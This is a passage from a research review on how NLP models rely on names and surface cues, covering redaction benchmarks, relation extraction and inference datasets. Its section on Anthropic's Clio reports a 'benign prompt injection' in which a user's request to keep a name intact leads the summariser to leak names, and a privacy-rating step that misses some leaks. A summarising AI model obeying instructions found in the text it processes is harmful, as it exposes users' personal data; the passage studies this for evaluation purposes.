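### Which names the models miss

The models received a prompt to list all the personal information in a text, sorted into categories such as names, places and affiliations. The prompt comes from Rescriber, a tool that helps people remove personal details from their messages to chatbots. Recall in the table is the share of names that a model labelled as a person's. The common names are the 200 most popular American first names of the past century. Flair is a conventional NER tagger. The unweighted averages are calculated from the other columns.

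| Model | Place | Organisation | Syndrome | Mineral | Bacterium | Weighted average | Unweighted average | Common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.996 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.993 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.981 |
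| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.865 |
| Flair | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.965 |

The weighted average counts every name equally, so syndrome-like names make up 43% of it and mineral-like names only 5%. The unweighted average counts each of the five kinds of name equally. Pham and colleagues use the weighted average in their table and the unweighted one in their text, which is why they give GPT-5-mini's average recall as both 0.86 and 0.82.

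The choice of average also affects the ranking. Llama 3.1 8B has the highest weighted average of all the systems tested, and GPT-5-mini has the highest unweighted average. Llama is a poor choice in practice because it misses 13% of the common names, while every other system misses at most 4%, and because about 4.5% of the names Llama reports don't match the real ones.

Flair beats GPT-5 and GPT-4o on both averages, even though a related tagger, Flair-LSTM, had the lowest score in Ghaddar and colleagues' table. Both results can be true because a tagger can recognise rare surnames well while making little use of the sentence.

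The models' errors also differ by kind of name. GPT-4o labels 33% of the organisation-like names as organisations and omits almost none, but it omits 84% of the mineral-like names. Part of this difference is probably due to the prompt, which has a category for affiliations but none for minerals, so a model that takes "Adomite" for a mineral has no category to list it under. The omissions are worse for privacy, because a tool may still remove a surname it mistakes for a company.

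### The name or the text?

The texts alone don't cause the errors. GPT-4o labelled 98.2% of the common names correctly across the 25 texts. The published percentages fit 5,000 tests, or 200 names in each text. If that is the count, GPT-4o labelled at least about 91% of the common names correctly in the five mineral texts, even if all its errors on common names occurred there. It labelled only 10% of the mineral-like names in those texts as people.

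The mineral-like names must therefore make the difference, but it's less clear why. They resemble the names of minerals and are also much rarer than "Mary" and "James". AmBench has no rare names that don't resemble other kinds of words, so it can't separate the effect of resemblance from that of rarity.

Pham and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of rarity by counting Google results for each name. Recall was generally higher for more frequent organisation-like and bacterium-like names. For mineral-like names, most models' recall rose only slightly with frequency, then fell for the most frequent names. So rarity seems to be only part of the explanation.

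The texts do influence the answers, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled at least 10% of the names in each ambiguous group inconsistently across the group's five texts, which have a similar structure and theme. For common names, every system was consistent on about 95% or more. A model that looked only at the name would always give the same answer, so these models must also be responding to small differences in wording, which is hard to call neglect of context. The models may be uncertain, so that a slight change in the text can change the answer.

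### Hints and newer models

Pham and colleagues also tried to improve the prompt. In one version, they told the model to consider carefully whether an unusual phrase could be a name. In another, they added an example in which the narrator has visited "Italys" and calls her charming, and explained that real people have this name.

The instruction alone helped only a little. With both the instruction and the example, the weighted average rose from 0.86 to 0.92 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.78 to 0.95 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's recall of mineral-like names rose from 0.33 to 0.83. One example can't have taught it hundreds of rare surnames, so it could probably already treat such words as names but didn't by default.

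The researchers call this a "cheat" example, because a developer wouldn't normally know the weakness in advance. The benchmark also can't measure whether the hint makes a model mislabel other words as people's names. Every text contains a person's name and none contains a real mineral or town, so a program that labelled every unfamiliar capitalised word as a person would get an almost perfect score. The article's false discovery rate mostly catches invented names, and wouldn't detect that a model had started to label actual minerals as people.

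Models have since improved without such hints. In an addendum, Pham and colleagues report that Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash score 0.92–0.93 overall, compared with 0.81 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.59 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The low scores in the main table therefore don't reflect how well the newest models perform. Pham and colleagues conclude that the best models may have overtaken conventional tools and that the benchmark needs to be harder.

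### Anthropic's Clio

Pham and colleagues also tested part of a working system. Anthropic uses Clio to study what people ask its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. Clio works in four steps:

1. Claude summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details and all proper nouns.
2. Clio groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small.
3. Claude writes a description of each remaining group.
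4. Claude rates how well each description protects privacy, from 1 to 5, and Clio drops those below 3.

Anthropic has published the prompts, so the researchers could run the summary and rating steps themselves. They used the models in Clio's published configuration, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old.

In one set of simulated conversations, a user asks a chatbot to help paraphrase an AmBench text. In the other, the user also asks it to keep the name "intact, even if it looks like a typo". This request is addressed to the chatbot, but the model summarising the conversation may follow it. Pham and colleagues call this a benign prompt injection because it interferes with the summariser even though the user means no harm.

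| Summaries that contain the name (%) | Without the request | With the request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place-like | 7.24 | 29.75 | +22.51 |
| Organisation-like | 0.00 | 0.81 | +0.81 |
| Syndrome-like | 0.03 | 0.09 | +0.06 |
| Mineral-like | 11.31 | 35.42 | +24.11 |
| Bacterium-like | 1.03 | 24.93 | +23.90 |
| Unweighted average | 3.92 | 18.20 | +14.28 |
| Common names | 7.60 | 7.58 | −0.02 |

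(The article prints the change for place-like names as 17.51, but its own percentages give 22.51.)

Leakage of ambiguous names rises more than fourfold, from 3.92% to 18.20%. If every name counts equally, as in the weighted recall figures, it rises from about 1.8% to 8.4%. The proportional increase is similar, but the rates are less than half as high because names that resemble those of organisations or syndromes hardly leak at all.

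The request makes no difference for common names, so it seems to cause leaks only when the name is also unfamiliar. But the request is less natural for common names, since "Mary" doesn't look like a typo the way "Danmark" does. Without the request, common names leak more than the average ambiguous name. The researchers attribute this mostly to names like Austin and Virginia, which are also places.

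Confusion about types can't explain all the leaks. The summariser is supposed to leave out every proper noun, so "Danmark" should not appear whether Claude reads it as a person or a country. Type confusion better explains the mineral-like names, because mineral names aren't proper nouns.

The rating step caught many of the leaks, but it was less reliable for ambiguous names. When the request caused a name to leak, the average rating was 1.36 for common names, 2.28 for ambiguous names and 3.35 for mineral-like names, the last of which is above Clio's threshold. However, the researchers rated summaries of single conversations, while Clio rates descriptions of groups of conversations. The 18.20% figure measures leakage from the first step only, so an analyst using Clio would probably see fewer names.

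### What people made of the same texts

Pham and colleagues gave some of the texts to 204 English-speaking adults. Each participant saw three texts and classified the name in each as a person, a location, an organisation or something else. Some texts had ambiguous names, and others had common names or the names of real things.

| Labelled as a person (%) | Ambiguous names | Real things | Common names |
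|---|---|---|---|
| Place texts | 87 | 71 | 100 |
| Organisation texts | 53 | 27 | 96 |
| Syndrome texts | 79 | 59 | 88 |
| Mineral texts | 33 | 23 | 100 |
| Bacterium texts | 77 | 20 | 100 |
| Average | 66 | 40 | 97 |

People labelled only 66% of the ambiguous names as human. This figure isn't directly comparable with the models' recall, because the researchers chose ambiguous names that models often got wrong. The individual figures are also uncertain, since each is based on about 40 answers if the answers were evenly spread.

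For minerals, human readers labelled 33% of the surnames and 23% of the real mineral names as people, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. When most readers also take "Bosite" for a mineral, a model that does so isn't necessarily using a shortcut. The text doesn't show whether the name refers to a person or a mineral, so the suffix is the best evidence available.

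In the bacterium texts, by contrast, people labelled 77% of the surnames as human but only 20% of the real bacteria, so the names themselves must contain some useful evidence. GPT-4o found 49% of the bacterium-like names, even though its set wasn't limited to difficult ones. It probably missed evidence that people could use, although its task was harder because the survey told people that each text contained exactly one name.

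The researchers also put 4,408 Reddit usernames, such as "panda-with-a-hug", into texts where they look like adjectives, as in "this ___ situation". GPT-5-mini found 37% of them, compared with 87% of the usernames of very active accounts. Missing evidence may explain much of this result too, since readers might well take such a phrase for an ordinary description.

Pham and colleagues reply that untrained volunteers are not the right standard for a privacy tool, and that people would be unlikely to overlook a name completely. They have a point about the standard, because a cautious tool could remove any word that might be a name, even if nobody could be sure. By that standard, leaving "Adomite" in the text fails to protect someone, but it isn't strong evidence that the model ignored the context.

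### Replacing the labels with symbols

*Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* seems to provide contrary evidence. It replaced CoNLL's labels with arbitrary symbols and concluded that language models don't rely on memorised labels. It tested eight open models with three to nine billion parameters on CoNLL-2003 and CleanCoNLL, a corrected version.

With five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the models did much worse than after fine-tuning. The paper reasons that a model that had memorised the labels should do well without fine-tuning. In one version of the symbol test, the instructions explained each symbol's meaning, and in the other, the models had to infer it from the training examples. On average, F1 differed by at most 0.17 points between the two versions.

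These results are reasonable evidence that the models weren't repeating labels they had seen in pretraining. They don't rule out reliance on the names, because even the CoNLL organisers' list, which ignores context, would pass the symbol test. If every LOC label in the training and test sets were replaced with C, the list would contain C instead of LOC and score the same.

The paper's error analysis suggests that knowledge of names does influence the models. Wrong types make up 38.2% of LLaMA3.1-8B's errors, compared with 29.0% for a BERT-based tagger. In a sentence about "Permian cash prices", LLaMA labelled "Permian" as a location, but the correct label is MISC because the word is used as an adjective. The paper attributes such errors to a conflict between the model's prior knowledge and the dataset's rules. This resembles name regularity bias, though here the model's answer is wrong partly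 because of a labelling convention.

To test reliance on names, researchers have to change the names and leave the labels alone. *MemoReason* made this kind of change for question answering. The small OLMo model lost between 0.8 and 6.7 points, allowing for the margin of error, so the effect is real but may be small.

### Students called Riemann

Another good test keeps the name and changes what it refers to. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Redact or Keep?* with transcripts of online mathematics lessons, where "Riemann" may be a student or part of "Riemann sums". They picked 130 transcripts that contain both students' names and names from the lesson material. Unlike AmBench, this set penalises removing too much, and the surrounding dialogue often shows who or what the name refers to.

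Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is newer than any model in AmBench's published results, found every student's name in one tutoring company's transcripts, but only 64% of what it removed was personal data. It apparently treated names from the lesson as people's names, which is the opposite of the errors with "Adomite". In the other company's transcripts, it found 94% of the names, and 99% of what it removed was personal data.

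Oddly, the same model missed more names in ordinary transcripts than in difficult ones, finding 77% at the first company and 39% at the second. The second company's lessons are much longer, and one small model in the study found fewer names in longer transcripts. But length can't be the whole reason, because that company's difficult transcripts are longer still.

Zhang and colleagues got better results by dividing the task. Two small taggers mark everything that might be personal, and a larger language model then decides whether to remove each item, using the dialogue around it and whether the tutor or the student is speaking. When a 31-billion-parameter model made these decisions, F1 on the difficult transcripts was 0.89 and 0.97 for the two companies, compared with 0.78 and 0.96 for Gemini. The comparison favours their system because they had trained it on other transcripts from the same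 companies. But training alone wasn't enough. When a 4-billion-parameter model made the decisions, only 41% of what it removed from the first company's transcripts was personal.

### Small models on ordinary names

Many organisations prefer small models that run on their own computers, but these can have trouble even with ordinary names. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, with the spaCy tagger on artificial texts full of personal details. Qwen found 73% of the people's names in tidy texts and 78% in texts with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation, while spaCy found 97% and 95%. Qwen did no worse on the messy texts, so messiness can't be why it misses names.

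OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a small model built to find personal data. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) warn that the model may miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and "honorific-heavy references". The last is surprising because an honorific usually signals that a person's name follows.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, independently evaluated the filter on 32 benchmarks. It scored 0.40 on people's names and 0.78 on email addresses. Its precision was lower than its recall in most kinds of text, so false alarms probably account for some of the low score on names. Differences in labelling may also contribute, because the filter is designed to mark only the names of private individuals and would lose points on any benchmark that also counts public figures.

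## Relations between two entities predicted from nearby words

After a program finds the names in a text, the next step is often to work out how they relate, such as who founded which company. In this task, called relation extraction, a model gets a sentence with two marked entities and either picks their relation from a fixed list or answers that the sentence states none of the listed relations.

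In the sentence "Clara Weiss was born in 1931, the daughter of Karl, a baker," the relation between "Clara Weiss" and "1931" is date of birth. There is no relation between "Karl" and "1931", because the sentence doesn't give Karl's date of birth. A model that checks only whether the sentence mentions a birth and whether the two marked entities are a person and a date will answer "date of birth" for both pairs. It relies on nearby words and would give the same answer whichever person in the sentence was marked.

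A model can also rely on the names alone. If its training data often present Bill Gates as the founder of Microsoft, the model may predict the "founder" relation for a sentence in which he only visits the company's offices.

Most experiments on this shortcut use TACRED, a dataset of 106,264 examples with 41 relations. About 80% of the examples are labeled "no relation". The F1 score gives no credit for correct "no relation" predictions, so a model can't score well by always predicting that label.

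### Context, names and types

Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Context or Names?*, measured how much each part of the input contributes. They used five kinds of input, shown here for Clara and 1931:

- the whole sentence, with both entities marked
- the context and the entities' types: "PERSON was born in DATE, the daughter of Karl, a baker"
- the context only: "SUBJECT was born in OBJECT, the daughter of Karl, a baker"
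- the names only: "Clara Weiss" and "1931"
- the types only: PERSON and DATE

The table gives F1 scores on TACRED, multiplied by 100. The CNN (convolutional neural network) is an older design than BERT, and MTB is BERT with extra pre-training on pairs of entities.

| Input | CNN | BERT | MTB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context and names | 54.7 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Context and types | 59.1 | 68.6 | 69.6 |
| Context only | 44.1 | 57.0 | 58.1 |
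| Names only | 43.4 | 46.6 | 43.3 |
| Types only | 29.5 | 27.7 | 30.4 |

BERT scores higher with only the context than with only the names, the reverse of the overall result for NER. But the names alone still give about two thirds of the full score, although they contain nothing of what the sentence states about them. Peng and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks leak superficial cues through names. The size of the leak varies between datasets. On Wiki80, which comes from Wikidata, BERT's accuracy is 78.1% with only the names and 91.3% with the whole sentence. On ChemProt, a biomedical dataset, its F1 is 46.3 with only the names and 79.2 with the whole sentence. The review *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness*, also from 2020, found cases where names alone gave better results than sentences with the names masked.

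BERT's score does not drop when names are replaced with their types, so when the context is visible, the type is nearly all the useful information in a name. Without the context, BERT scores 19 points higher with names than with types. Some of this gap probably comes from memorized names, which can cause errors when the context is visible. In one sentence, a woman "was born in Washington state", but BERT predicted that she lived there. In the training set, "Washington" occurs only with the relation for state of residence.

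Names can also provide legitimate evidence that entity types don't. One sentence calls a boy both "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw". A model given only PERSON in place of each name can't detect that the names overlap, and BERT missed the relation.

Peng and colleagues also examined a sample of the errors that BERT made only when the names were hidden. In 42% of them, the sentence clearly expressed the relation. In the other 58%, the context was ambiguous or gave too little information. For example, the hidden name "Iraq" after "transferred to Camp Hope" could be a country or a state. The researchers suspect that BERT normally gets the clear cases right by relying on superficial cues in the names. It may also be using the entity types, which is reasonable.

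To improve the use of context, they gave BERT extra pre-training on 867,278 Wikipedia sentences whose entities have a known relation in Wikidata. A mask hid each name with a probability of 0.7. Training pulled together the representations of sentences with the same relation, such as one about SpaceX and Musk and one about Microsoft and Gates, and pushed others apart. If **a** and **b** represent two matching sentences and **b**ᵢ represents each non-matching one, the loss is

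−log [e^(**a**·**b**) / (e^(**a**·**b**) + Σᵢ e^(**a**·**b**ᵢ))]

which is low when **a**·**b** is much larger than every **a**·**b**ᵢ. BERT also continued its usual training on hidden words.

Peng and colleagues' method raised F1 only from 68.3 to 69.5 with all of TACRED's training data, and the context-only score from 57.0 to 59.3. With 1% of the data, it raised F1 from 21.1 to 48.5. Masking can't fully explain this gain, because MTB's pre-training hides names at the same rate, yet MTB reached only 30.4 with 1% of the data. Peng and colleagues' method also pairs sentences about different entities, which gives the model more varied examples of each relation.

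### The right phrase and the wrong person

A model can score well when given only the context and still not use that context properly. For example, it can recognise the phrase "was born in" but pair a person with the wrong date of birth. Rosenman, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Exposing Shallow Heuristics of Relation Extraction Models with Challenge Data*, built a test for this error. They call the rule behind it the event+type heuristic, by which a model accepts a relation if the sentence mentions it and the marked entities have suitable types, without checking that it holds between those two entities.

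The rule works on TACRED because its makers labelled only some of the entity pairs in each sentence and favoured those likely to be related. If a sentence mentions a birth, the marked person is therefore usually the one who was born. Most "no relation" examples come from sentences that don't mention any of the relations. Only 3.46% of TACRED's sentences have pairs with different labels, so cases like Karl's are rare in both the training and test data, and getting them wrong barely lowers a model's score.

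A classifier sometimes predicts a relation from the entity types alone. The TACRED dataset has only one relation between a person and a religion. Rosenman and colleagues ran a RoBERTa classifier on 21,284 Wikipedia sentences that mention both, and it predicted that relation in 38% of them. They checked 100 of these predictions and judged 42 to be wrong.

They built their challenge set, CRE, in three steps:

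1. They trained a SpanBERT classifier on TACRED and ran it on more than 10 million Wikipedia sentences.
2. They kept sentences in which it had given the same relation to at least two pairs, as a model might do with Clara and 1931 and with Karl and 1931. At least one of the answers was probably wrong.
3. They sampled 100 sentences for each of 30 relations, and two of them labelled by hand whether the relation held for each pair.

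The resulting dataset has 3,000 real sentences with 10,844 entity pairs. The relation holds for 44% of the pairs (true pairs) and not for the rest (false pairs). In 57% of the sentences, at least two pairs have conflicting labels, so a model can't get them all right from the phrase and the entity types alone.

| Model | F1 on TACRED | CRE accuracy, true pairs (%) | False pairs (%) | All pairs (%) |
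|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT classifier | 70.8 | 89.7 | 42.5 | 63.5 |
| BERT classifier | 67.5 | 70.0 | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| KnowBERT classifier | 71.5 | 84.2 | 62.9 | 72.4 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 71.3 | 82.9 | 65.3 | 73.1 |
| SpanBERT, question answering | 59.1 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 75.5 |
| BERT, question answering | 52.0 | 62.9 | 70.9 | 67.4 |
| ALBERT, question answering | 61.4 | 71.5 | 78.8 | 75.3 |

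A model that accepted every pair would score 100% on the true pairs and 0% on the false ones. SpanBERT comes closest to this pattern, partly because a sentence entered the set only if SpanBERT had accepted at least two of its pairs. The other classifiers are a fairer test. KnowBERT and RoBERTa wrongly accept more than a third of the false pairs, and their accuracy on these is 18 to 21 points lower than on true pairs. For BERT, the difference is only about 5 points. BERT wrongly accepts many pairs and wrongly rejects many others, so the heuristic probably explains fewer of its errors.

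Rosenman and colleagues also added the pairs to TACRED's own test set. RoBERTa's F1 was 82.5 with the true pairs added and 54.5 with the false ones. This gap exaggerates the heuristic's effect, so the separate accuracies are better evidence. Almost any imperfect model would score lower with the false pairs, because true pairs can't produce false alarms and false pairs can't produce correct detections.

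### Asking questions instead

The question-answering models in the table learned to find answers in a passage, not to classify pairs. Rosenman and colleagues therefore turned each pair into two questions, one about each entity. For example, the questions for checking whether Mark founded FB are "Who founded FB?" and "What did Mark found?" They accepted the relation if the model answered either question correctly. For Karl, one question would be "When was Karl born?", and the model should indicate that the passage doesn't contain the answer. The models were trained to do this, because their training data, SQuAD 2.0, include unanswerable questions.

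These models reject 71% to 79% of the false pairs. A likely reason is that the question mentions Karl, so a model has to connect the birth with him instead of just detecting that a birth is mentioned. But the models were also trained on different data from the classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the questions or the data made the difference.

The improvement comes partly from accepting fewer pairs, including true ones. BERT's overall accuracy on CRE is almost the same when it answers questions (67.4%) as when it works as a classifier (67.1%), so the change mostly replaced false alarms with missed relations. SpanBERT gained 12 points overall, but the selection of sentences had put its classifier at a disadvantage. On TACRED, all three question-answering models did much worse than the classifiers, which had trained on that dataset.

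Adding more varied training examples had a clearer benefit. Rosenman and colleagues added half of CRE to TACRED's training set, making it about 8% larger, and tested the classifiers on the other half. RoBERTa's accuracy on false pairs rose from 68.0% to 82.6%, while its accuracy on true pairs fell only from 85.4% to 83.4%. SpanBERT's accuracy on false pairs doubled, from 41.6% to 83.4%. Both models' scores on TACRED hardly changed. The researchers recommend labelling every relevant pair in a test sentence, or at least every pair with the same entity types as one already labelled.

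### Subtracting the entity-only prediction

A different remedy targets reliance on names and needs no retraining. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, ask what a model would have answered without the context, and subtract that from its answer. Their method, CoRE, runs the model on three inputs and combines the scores for each relation:

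Y_final = Y_x − λ₁ Y_(x̄,e) − λ₂ Y_x̄

- Y_x contains the scores for the whole sentence.
- Y_(x̄,e) contains the scores when a mask hides the context and only the entities remain.
- Y_x̄ contains the scores when a mask hides everything, which shows the labels that the model prefers in general.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ control how much to subtract. The researchers choose them once, on separate validation data, from values between −2 and 2.

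One of their examples concerns a woman called Bibi, whose fellow farm workers demanded that she convert to Islam. The correct label is "no relation", but the classifier answered that Islam was her religion. Suppose it gave that relation a score of 4 and "no relation" a score of 3, and that with only the names the scores were 4 and 1. With λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0, the final scores are 4 − 2 = 2 for religion and 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for "no relation", so the answer changes to the correct one. (The numbers are invented, but CoRE did correct this error.)

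"Religion" is the only TACRED relation that links a person with a religion, so the model may be predicting it from the entity types rather than from memory of the names. The entity-only prediction combines what the model has learned about particular names with what it infers from their types, and CoRE subtracts both.

CoRE raised the F1 of LUKE, one of the strongest classifiers at the time, from 72.7 to 74.6 on TACRED. On a test set filtered to keep only examples where the entity-only prediction was wrong, F1 averaged over the relations rose much more, from 51.9 to 69.3. But this filter favours CoRE because it removes every example in which the names point to the correct answer, where subtracting their influence could do harm.

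### New names in the same sentences

In *How Fragile is Relation Extraction under Entity Replacements?* (2023), Wang, Hooi and colleagues replaced the names of people and organisations in TACRED's test set with random names of the same type from Wikipedia. If the model still gave the right answer, they tried other names, up to 200 times. The results are therefore close to a worst case and don't show how well a model handles typical new names.

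In *Rethinking Relation Extraction*, He, Chu and colleagues (2025) built another version, called DREB. They chose replacement names that helped a names-only model as little as possible, then used GPT-2 to select the most natural-sounding sentences. DREB also kept the original proportions of the relations, whereas CoRE's filtered test set had far fewer "no relation" examples than TACRED. A model could therefore do better on CoRE's test set just by predicting relations more often.

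The table gives F1 before and after the replacements. IRE is a classifier that receives each entity's type as well as its name.

| Model | 2023 test: original | New names | DREB: original | New names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUKE | 72.7 | 45.0 | 70.8 | 44.4 |
| LUKE with CoRE | 74.6 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 47.9 |
| LUKE with MixDebias | – | – | 69.9 | 62.4 |
| IRE | 74.6 | 49.3 | 71.3 | 50.9 |
| IRE with CoRE | 74.7 | 64.2 | 70.4 | 55.0 |
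| IRE with MixDebias | – | – | 72.0 | 70.0 |

(The 2023 paper gives LUKE's relative drop as 44%, but its scores imply 38%.)

Both tests show that models rely heavily on names, though some of the sentences with replaced names are odd. In one sentence from the 2023 test, "Arline Kercher", the mother of a woman called Kercher, is renamed "Sanju Yadav", and the daughter is renamed "Matti Koistinen". The word "mother" still indicates the relation, but the two no longer share a surname, and Matti is usually a man's name.

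CoRE helps much less on DREB than on the earlier test, possibly because its subtraction mainly corrects for names that suggest a wrong relation. The names in DREB don't suggest any particular relation, and subtraction does little to help a model that relies on familiar names to recognise the right relation.

MixDebias, He and colleagues' method, trains the model on copies of each sentence with different names and penalises it if its predictions change. Without this part, LUKE's score on DREB falls from 62.4 to 45.8. The training resembles the test, which probably helps, but the new names in training come from TACRED and those in the test from Wikidata. As with Rosenman and colleagues' extra examples, changing the training data helped more than correcting the output.

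### Large language models

Large language models don't need training on TACRED's pairs, but they may still rely on names. *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on whole documents, with one or three worked examples. Both models scored lower when the names in the documents changed. Those models are now old, and newer results on ordinary benchmarks don't show whether newer models rely on names. For example, the prompts in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), which compares small models with frontier ones, include both the sentence and the two names, so a good score doesn't show which of them a model used.

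The best recent evidence comes from a related task, labeling a person's occupation, age and country from a short text. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested three current models on this task. They put the names of 995 famous people into texts about ordinary lives and compared the results with those for invented names in the same texts. When the text contradicted what the models had learned about a celebrity, such as by describing a namesake as a plumber in Winnipeg, none of the models gave the learned answer.

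When the text contained no relevant information, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered that they couldn't determine these facts. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation in 17.0% of cases, their age group in 14.9% and their country in 6.8%, but never did so for invented names. When told that "Sheryl Crow" liked long walks and had a vegetable garden, it classified her as an entertainer. Promising a bonus for specific answers raised the figure for occupations to 29.3%. Masking the name, or warning that the person might only share a famous person's name, reduced it to zero.

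This suggests that models now rely more on a clear statement in the text than on a famous name, at least in short texts with explicit instructions. Older classifiers often failed to do this. If the text states no relation but the prompt pushes a model to name one, the model could still answer from remembered facts.

Wang and Song's labelling texts each describe one person, so they can't show whether a model would assign Karl his daughter's date of birth. In a slightly closer test, they asked models to rate job applicants, and added to some profiles that the applicant had once met a celebrity at an airport. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna's leadership ratings rose by 0.19 on average when the profile contained little else and fell by 0.25 when it was more detailed. A name near the applicant's affected the rating slightly, but a rating isn't a relation between two people. CRE would be a more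 direct test for current models, because it covers several pairs in the same sentence and has known answers. It has been public since 2020, though, so new sentences of the same kind would be safer.

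## Inference and multiple-choice questions answered from part of the input

In natural language inference (NLI), a model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). One premise in SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 pairs, is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock" and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." It leaves open whether she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family.

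The label describes how the premise and hypothesis relate, much as "date of birth" describes how Clara and 1931 relate, so a model that sees only one of them should do little better than guess. For example, if the premise described a woman giving sticks away, it would entail the sentence about not taking money.

### Labels without the premise

In practice such models do much better than that. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained fastText on hypotheses alone. FastText is a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. They also tested it on MultiNLI (MNLI), whose premises come from fiction, letters, telephone speech and other sources.

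| Test set | Most common label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 |
| MNLI, same sources as in training | 35.4 | 53.9 |
| MNLI, new sources | 35.2 | 52.3 |

The clues come from the way people wrote the hypotheses. For both datasets, a crowd worker read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind, and the workers seem to have found quick ways to do this. They contradicted captions about an activity by writing that somebody was sleeping, and captions about a dog by mentioning a cat. For entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". For neutral hypotheses, they added a reason or an adjective, which made these sentences longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. SNLI's example turned "Two dogs are running through a field" into "There are animals outdoors", and "outdoors" and "animal" are among the five words most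 typical of entailment in the dataset.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. Their neural classifier beat the most common label on six of them, with the largest gains on SNLI and MNLI, the two whose hypotheses people had written from scratch. To find the giveaway words, they calculated the share of each word's occurrences that have a given label:

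*p*(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

In SNLI, all 52 counted occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping".

A hypothesis's grammar can also be a clue to its label. In a dataset called FN+, a program made hypotheses by swapping words in the premise, and bad swaps often produced bad grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 of these hypotheses by hand and found that 78% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 29% of the others.

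Some of the classifier's correct answers without the premise may reflect ordinary knowledge more than a shortcut. On a dataset about the properties of people and things, it was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for always guessing the most common label. It correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and "Mr. Falls was sentient", and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which fits the ordinary knowledge that people can feel things and campaigns can't. These examples are still poor tests of inference, because nobody needs the premise to answer them.

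Gururangan and colleagues also split the test sets into "easy" examples, which their classifier had got right, and "hard" ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three models that used both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The drop is consistent with that, but a model that used only the classifier's clues would get almost none of the hard examples right, because the classifier failed on all of them. The best model must also have used other information, presumably from the premise.

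Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) had three large language models write hypotheses, and classifiers could again predict the labels without the premises. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models may share habits that differ from people's.

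### Choosing between answers by their form

Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness when the right and wrong answers differ in style. In the Story Cloze task, a model reads a four-sentence story and picks one of two endings. Poliak and colleagues recount that other researchers got the best results of the time with a linear classifier that used only the writing style of the endings. Sentence length, sentiment and negation were enough for high accuracy.

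To try to prevent this, SWAG, another multiple-choice dataset, uses wrong answers that fooled a set of classifiers, including some that saw only part of the input. BERT then solved the dataset easily when given the full input. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, take this as evidence that answers chosen to defeat weak classifiers may still contain patterns that a stronger model can exploit. It's also possible that BERT was better at the task.

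Developers now train and test models on a related task, choosing between a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt. *UNMASK*, an automatic system for finding cues, searched RewardBench2, a benchmark of such choices. In the safety examples, one kind of apologetic refusal predicted the label every time it occurred. In another group of examples, nine of the ten strongest cues involved length or formatting rather than particular words. The search did not test any model that makes these choices, so it shows only that the cues are available.

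### A rule about shared words

Some cues need both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models assume a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. The rule gives the right answer for this pair:

- Premise: "The judge was paid by the actor."
- Hypothesis: "The actor paid the judge."

If "judge" and "actor" change places in the premise, the two sentences still share the same words, but the premise no longer entails the hypothesis. A model that relies on shared words will answer "entailment" both before and after the swap.

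The researchers built a test set called HANS from this rule and two narrower versions of it:

| What the hypothesis repeats | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
| Words in any order | The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. |
| Words in an unbroken row | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| A complete clause or phrase | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

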